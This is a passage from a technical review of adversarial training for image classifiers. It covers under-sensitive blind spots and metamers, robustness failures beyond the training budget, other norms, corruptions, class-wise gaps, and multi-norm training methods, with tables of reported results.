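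Distance complicates the comparison too. Every robust network's final images stayed further from their targets, so the triangles covered less of the way to the other classes. In the paper's tests on the standard ResNet-50, triangle confidence fell from 0.91 after 100 steps to 0.70 after 200 and 0.56 after 400. The robust ResNet-50 had a triangle confidence of 0.83 at an LPIPS of 0.057, similar to the standard network's 0.064 after 200 steps. Distance may therefore explain up to about half of the increase, though LPIPS is only one way to match the images. The robust network's final images also had much larger differences at individual pixels, up to 0.75 on average, and sometimes showed visible traces of the source.

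The standard network's final image is close to the target because the network is over-sensitive. The image differs from the terrier photograph by about two brightness levels on average, and by no more than about 12 at any pixel. It is an ordinary adversarial example of the terrier. Adversarial training makes such examples harder to find, so it shortens the arms of the star. In the ResNet-50, it also seems to make the region between the arms much more uniform.

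A network's high confidence inside a triangle isn't always a mistake, since the blends near the source image still show a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues judged the images by eye and with automatic measures, but didn't ask people where the goose disappeared. Their results show that robust networks have large blind spots outside the training budget, but not that adversarial training makes these larger in general.

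### Metamers

Another experiment suggests that adversarial training makes a network's blind spots more like those of people. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for networks by starting from random noise and adjusting its pixels until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image. They accepted the result only if the match was close and the network gave both images the same class. People then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories.

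For standard networks, metamers from the early layers still looked like the original image. Those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people classified them correctly at close to the chance rate of about 6%. The networks therefore responded in the same way to images that looked completely different to people. Neither training without labels nor training on images with altered textures solved this problem in the late layers.

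Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable for all five of the robust vision networks first tested. Training with random noise of the same size didn't have this effect. Metamers from the late layers were still less recognisable than natural images for every network. Adding a smoothness requirement to the search for metamers made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did.

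Greater robustness didn't reliably improve recognisability further. Across 26 vision networks, the two correlated at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and wasn't statistically significant. Some other effect of the training, such as robust networks' smoother, more image-like gradients, may explain the improvement.

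In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched the activations of several networks in turn to reduce the effect of any single network's quirks. Groups of convolutional networks, which detect local patterns with sliding filters, produced recognisable metamers even from late layers, with or without adversarial training. Groups of robust vision transformers produced natural-looking images that scored poorly. But the scores came from about 25 other networks rather than from people, and the researchers note that small changes can mislead those networks when a person would still recognise the image.

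*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that changes an image as much as possible while keeping one unit's response the same. In a robust ResNet-50, the search found the particular kinds of variation that each unit had learned to ignore. Tests that use fixed changes, such as rotation, can miss these.

Vision scientists now use robust networks to study human vision. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because earlier work had found it approximated human metamers best. They altered photographs along directions taken from the network's features until participants could tell the altered version from the original. Participants were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features than in later-layer ones. The network responds to these changes and people miss them, so the results concern the network's over-sensitivity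 more than its blind spots.

### How both findings can be true

The two kinds of experiment hold different things constant. Level Set Traversal preserves one number, the confidence in the source class, whereas a metamer from the layer before the logits of a ResNet-50 has to match 2,048 features. Two images can differ in many of those features and still receive the same confidence, because the final layer and the softmax discard the difference. Adversarial training can therefore bring the features closer to human perception while the final decision still changes too little when the image changes.

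Tramèr and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their results with those of Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to give two images of different classes nearly the same internal representation in a robust network. The MNIST test concerns only the final class. When a 3 is changed into a 5, a network's internal representation can change, but too little to cross the decision boundary, so the network still classifies the image as a 3.

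But the choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, since Feather and colleagues also found more recognisable metamers at the final stage of robust networks. The searches also differ, because a metamer search starts from noise and accepts any image that matches, while Level Set Traversal and the MNIST attack deliberately steer the image towards another class. Most images reached from noise may show the right object, even if a few directions lead to the wrong one.

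The MNIST attack also stays within a fixed distance of the original image, while a metamer can be any distance from it. If training makes a network give the same answer throughout a small region that contains both a 3 and a 5, the network will make errors in that region. Metamers that start from noise may never come near that region. A fair comparison would run all the tests on the same pairs of standard and robust networks and ask people to judge every image.

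### Proposed remedies

A smaller budget prevents the most direct conflict, in which the network is trained to give the wrong answer for an image whose class has changed. But the right size differs between images, and nobody knows it in advance. A small budget may also not be enough, because Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST with small budgets were still more under-sensitive than a standard network. Pang and colleagues' definition of robust error, in which the target changes with the image, does not in principle require a constant answer, but none of these studies tested it for blind spots.

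Data augmentation can weaken the overly robust features. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits rotated and shifted before each attack. As intended, this made it harder for a network to give the same answer under large changes, and the networks agreed with people more often on digits whose class had changed. Networks trained with large budgets still did worse than a standard network.

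Jacobsen and colleagues changed the loss function in their 2018 paper. They trained a second classifier to predict the class from the numbers that the invertible network ignores when classifying, and trained the invertible network to make that prediction fail. Because an invertible network can't discard information, the class information has to move into the logits. When they then swapped the ignored numbers between two MNIST digits, the style changed but the digit didn't.

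They also tested the method on digits with an added clue. The position of a single pixel revealed the class in one version, and the background texture revealed it in the other. At test time they removed the pixel and assigned the textures at random. The table gives the error rates on those test digits.

| Added clue | ResNet, ordinary loss | Invertible network, ordinary loss | Invertible network, new loss |
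|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel position | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports improvements of up to 38 points over the ResNet, but with the same architecture, the gains are 22 and 14 points. The remaining errors are high for handwritten digits, and the researchers didn't combine the method with adversarial training or test it on photographs.

Changing the architecture can also help. Many networks shrink their internal images without first removing fine detail, which creates false patterns. Feather and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One reduces these false patterns, and the other has a first stage that imitates the brain's visual cortex. The two were equally robust to adversarial attacks, but the metamers of the version that reduces false patterns were much more recognisable.

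Balasubramanian and colleagues think it would be difficult to fix the blind spots by training on them, as adversarial training does with adversarial examples. This is because their algorithm needs 200 to 400 steps per image, while PGD training on CIFAR-10 typically uses about ten or fewer. After ten steps, the algorithm's final image still looks clearly different from the target. Teaching a network to separate particular pairs of classes would probably not be enough either, since the arms of high confidence extend towards images of every other class.

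## Where can small changes still fool a robust network?

Some papers also use "blind spot" for an image that is classified correctly but is unlike the training data, so that a small perturbation can still fool the network. The network is over-sensitive around such images, unlike in the regions described in the previous section, where it is under-sensitive. Robust networks are also over-sensitive to changes they weren't trained on, such as larger perturbations, perturbations bounded in a different norm, and small shifts in the position of pixels.

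### Distance from the training images

In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial training protects images less the further they are from the training set. Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are, so they compared features from a late layer of a network. For each test image, they calculated the average ℓ2 distance between its features and those of the five nearest training images. They then attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and a similar network for Fashion-MNIST, with the same perturbation limits used in training.

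On all three data sets, the attack tended to succeed more often on images further from the training set. The trend was similar with features from standard and robust networks. On CIFAR-10, it also held for distances averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours.

They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to estimate how much the feature distributions of training and test images differed. The success rates below cover only correctly classified images.

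| Data set | ℓ∞ budget | Divergence, robust network's features | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 6.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.571 | 37.9% |

This comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only three data sets, each with a different budget. The trend within each data set is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that distance causes the failures. Unusual images may also be harder to classify and so lie closer to a decision boundary.

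### Changing the contrast

Zhang and colleagues then scaled and shifted every pixel value to try to create inputs that the training data didn't cover. They used pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and replaced each value x with αx + β. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0 change a black background from 0 to 0.05, a very dark grey, and white strokes from 1 to 0.95. The table gives results for the robust MNIST network, and its last column uses a budget reduced in proportion to the contrast.

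| α | β | Background | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success, ε = 0.3 | Attack success, ε = 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 52.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

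Certified defences failed in the same way. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained an MNIST network to be easy to certify at ε = 0.1. Transforming the digits with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 left its accuracy almost unchanged at 97.4% but raised attack success from 2.2% to 86.4%. The same transformation raised attack success from 12.2% to 58.9% for a network by Aman Sinha and colleagues with an ℓ2 budget of 2. These results don't contradict any certificate, because the transformed digit is a different image from the certified one.

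The transformed digits seem easier to attack because their background pixels can be raised to values that did not occur in training. During training, an attack could raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3. If the background starts at 0.05, the same budget can raise it to 0.35. The highest background value that the attack can reach predicts its success rate throughout the table: 15.2% at 0.32, 52.3% at 0.34, 75.2% at 0.35, about 94% at 0.40 and more than 99% at 0.50. This explanation is simpler and fits the numbers better than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the transformations move digits into gaps in the training data. Their own distance measure hardly changed, even at α = 0.7.

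This would also explain why accuracy stayed high before the attack, since none of the transformations alone changes any pixel by more than 0.3. The experiment may mostly show what happens when the total change from an ordinary digit exceeds the limit used in training. It is still a failure, because a digit on a dark grey background is a valid digit, and the network should resist the same perturbation there.

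### Why training doesn't control the Jacobian everywhere

The adversarial training objective depends only on the network's output within ε of the training images, so it doesn't directly limit the Jacobian anywhere else. The output has to change somewhere between the classes, so the Jacobian can't be small everywhere.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, with one training example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1, and the budget allows changes of up to 0.1. If a network outputs −1 from −0.1 to 0.1 and 1 from 0.9 to 1.1, no change within the budget affects its output on either example. Between 0.1 and 0.9, its output must rise by 2, so its average slope there is 2.5, and training doesn't determine where the rise is steepest. If the output crosses zero at 0.42, the network correctly classifies a new class A input at 0.4, but increasing that input by 0.03 changes the classification to B.

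In practice, some robustness carries over to new images because the network uses the same weights for every input. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a fall in gradient norms on training images does not necessarily carry over to test images.

*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) proves that if a network resists changes to its training images, its expected loss stays low on any distribution within a bounded distance of the training distribution. This guarantee applies to unattacked inputs from the new distribution, so it is consistent with the MNIST network's high accuracy and poor robustness after the contrast change.

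Images from a different data set can be even further from the training data. *Better the Devil You Know* (2019) reports that attacks starting from such images made robust CIFAR-10 networks predict a chosen class up to four times as often as attacks starting from CIFAR-10 images. Many of these images belong to none of the ten classes, so the error is more a false detection than a loss of accuracy.

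### Larger budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with five ℓ∞ budgets and tested each against 20-step PGD at all five budgets.

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
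| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Robustness falls quickly, though not abruptly, when perturbations exceed the training budget. A network loses less robustness when its training budget is larger than necessary. The network trained at 8/255 is as robust at 4/255 as the one trained at 4/255, although its clean accuracy is 4.4 points lower.

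Choosing the training budget at random from the five gave 87.6% clean accuracy and 39.2% at 8/255, another compromise between the two. Hou and Liu therefore built a network that takes the expected budget as a second input and uses it to rescale and shift the internal features. It reached 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% at 8/255. These figures appear to use different settings of the second input, each matched to the attack, so a user who doesn't know the attacker's budget can't expect both at once. In one test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a WideResNet-28-10 of this kind had only 21.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for one trained at that budget.

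### Other norms

*Adversarial Frontiers* compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with the usual budgets, and under an ℓ1 attack that could change an image's colour values by a total of up to 12. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of the networks on 1,000 images.

| Norms used in training | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
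| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The first network has the highest ℓ∞ robustness of the 20, but it withstands the ℓ1 attack on fewer than one image in ten. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 12 can change twelve colour values from zero to full brightness. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 changes each value by at most 8/255 of that range, so the network never trains on such large changes to single values.

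The network trained on all three norms is less robust to every attack than the one trained only on ℓ2. The ℓ2 network is newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norms, but it shows that better training can matter more than training on the norm the attack uses.

### Spatial and colour changes

Norm limits also exclude many changes that people barely notice. Moving an edge by one pixel can turn black pixels white, a far larger change than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet networks on attacks not used in their training, including four new ones, and found that existing defences gave little protection.

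A larger study, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested 706 robust networks. Its attacks included a spatial attack that moves pixels slightly, one that changes colours, and two that limit visual difference as measured by LPIPS. Robust accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ attack barely predicted robustness to the spatial attack or to one of the LPIPS attacks. It predicted robustness to colour changes, larger budgets and other norms much better.

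The table compares training methods on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average over the spatial, colour and two LPIPS attacks.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.4% | 49.4% | 19.1% |
| Colour changes | 93.4% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Spatial changes | 86.2% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| LPIPS | 71.6% | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial and colour, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 25.0% |
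| ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial and colour, worst loss | 84.0% | 25.6% | 30.2% |

LPIPS training gives the broadest protection against these four attacks, but two of them use the same measure as the training. Its clean accuracy is also 11.8 points below that of ℓ∞ training, even though it used a ResNet-50 and ℓ∞ training used a smaller ResNet-18. Averaging the losses for several attacks doesn't reduce clean accuracy in this comparison, but it lowers ℓ∞ robustness by 9.5 points and raises robustness to the other attacks by only 5.9.

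### Corruptions and new photographs

Li and colleagues also tested the networks on 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, and on four newly collected or restyled versions of each data set. These changes lowered the accuracy of the study's best CIFAR-10 network from 93.2% to 76.0% without an attack, and from 70.7% to 44.4% under an ℓ∞ attack.

The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks lost an average of 18 points of robust accuracy, but they lost 30 under fog and 32 under reduced contrast. With one training method, the loss under Gaussian noise was 46 points, compared with an average of 9. A network that scores well on ordinary test images can therefore still be severely vulnerable to one kind of corruption.

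Li and colleagues warn that more robust networks lose more robustness under these changes. The loss is larger in percentage points, but the best network in their main table keeps 63% of its robust accuracy, while the weakest, which starts at 43.3%, keeps 58%. By extending the trend in a straight line, they predicted that a network with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images would reach only 66% on the changed ones. No existing network is close enough to perfect robustness to test that prediction.

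Accuracy under corruption and robustness to attacks are largely separate problems. CARD-Deck, then the leading method for common corruptions, had 83.5% accuracy on the changed CIFAR-10 images but only 1.0% robust accuracy on the originals. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard ones. Once their lower clean accuracy was accounted for, the robust networks did about as well as the standard ones on corrupted images but worse on ObjectNet, a data set that breaks familiar associations, such as that between an object and its usual background. This suggests that adversarial training can make a network rely more on such associations.

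### Differences between classes

An average also hides differences between classes. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared the ℓ2 robustness of 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained by various methods. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of them and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" most often had the highest. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes such gaps to the distances between classes. Cats resemble dogs, birds and deer more than cars and trucks, and ordinary adversarial training minimises an average loss that does not account for this difference.

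Training with larger perturbations seems to widen the gaps in robustness between classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which a larger perturbation budget during training increased this variance.

Studies disagree on whether robustness varies more between classes in more robust networks. Shah and colleagues found a larger gap between the best and worst class in these networks, whereas Croce and colleagues had reported that disparities shrink as robustness improves. The choice of measure may explain the conflict. The gap in *GF-Score* is an absolute difference, which tends to grow when all the scores rise. *GF-Score* also reports a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average. It averages 0.16 for the eight networks with the highest robust accuracy and 0.23 for the other nine, so relative inequality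 is lower in the more robust group.

Shah and colleagues describe the scores as certified lower bounds. They calculate them without running any attack, from how far the true class leads the other classes in the network's outputs. But the scores depend on the scale of the logits, so some of the differences may reflect confidence instead of robustness.

Most remedies treat classes differently during training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reviews several. Fair Robust Learning adjusts each class's loss weight and perturbation size according to how accurately the network classifies it. CFA also sets the attack separately for each class, and WAT trains for the worst-performing class instead of the average. DAFA shifts robustness between similar classes, which could help cats but hurt dogs.

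### Training on several norms

A network is robust to the union of several threat models only if it classifies an image correctly under every attack those models allow. The simplest training methods average the losses from the different norms or train on whichever attack raises the loss most. Multi steepest descent (MSD) takes the second approach, choosing the norm that raises the loss most at each step of building the attack.

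*Generalist++* (2025) trains a separate copy of the network for each norm, averages the copies' weights, and periodically restarts every copy from that average. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, average loss | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
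| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| *Generalist++*, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| *Generalist++*, clean images, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% |

MSD lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points compared with ℓ∞ training and slightly improves robustness to both attacks. Averaging the losses raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 4.9 points. The two-norm version of *Generalist++* improves clean accuracy and robustness to both attacks. Adding a third copy trained on clean images raises clean accuracy by another 1.1 points but lowers accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 3.0 points.

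The paper also reports a "union" accuracy of 55.7% for the two-norm version, but this is the average of the two attack results. The true union accuracy can't exceed the lower result, 46.2%.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, argue that robustness to one norm conflicts with robustness to others when a network uses a single set of weights for all of them. They start with one network trained against ℓ1 attacks and another trained against ℓ∞ attacks, then train a curve that connects the two through the space of weights. Networks near each end of the curve are more robust to the attacks used to train the network at that end, while some in the middle are more robust to ℓ2 attacks. The method copies the most influential layers from several points on the curve, and a small router selects which copy processes each image.

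An attacker could try to send an image to the copy least robust to the attack, so Zhang and Wang exclude points on the curve with poor robustness to any of the norms. They report higher clean accuracy than the strongest rival method, and union accuracy 2.4 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points higher on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The rival methods also train on several norms, so these gains don't show how much clean accuracy their method loses relative to standard training.
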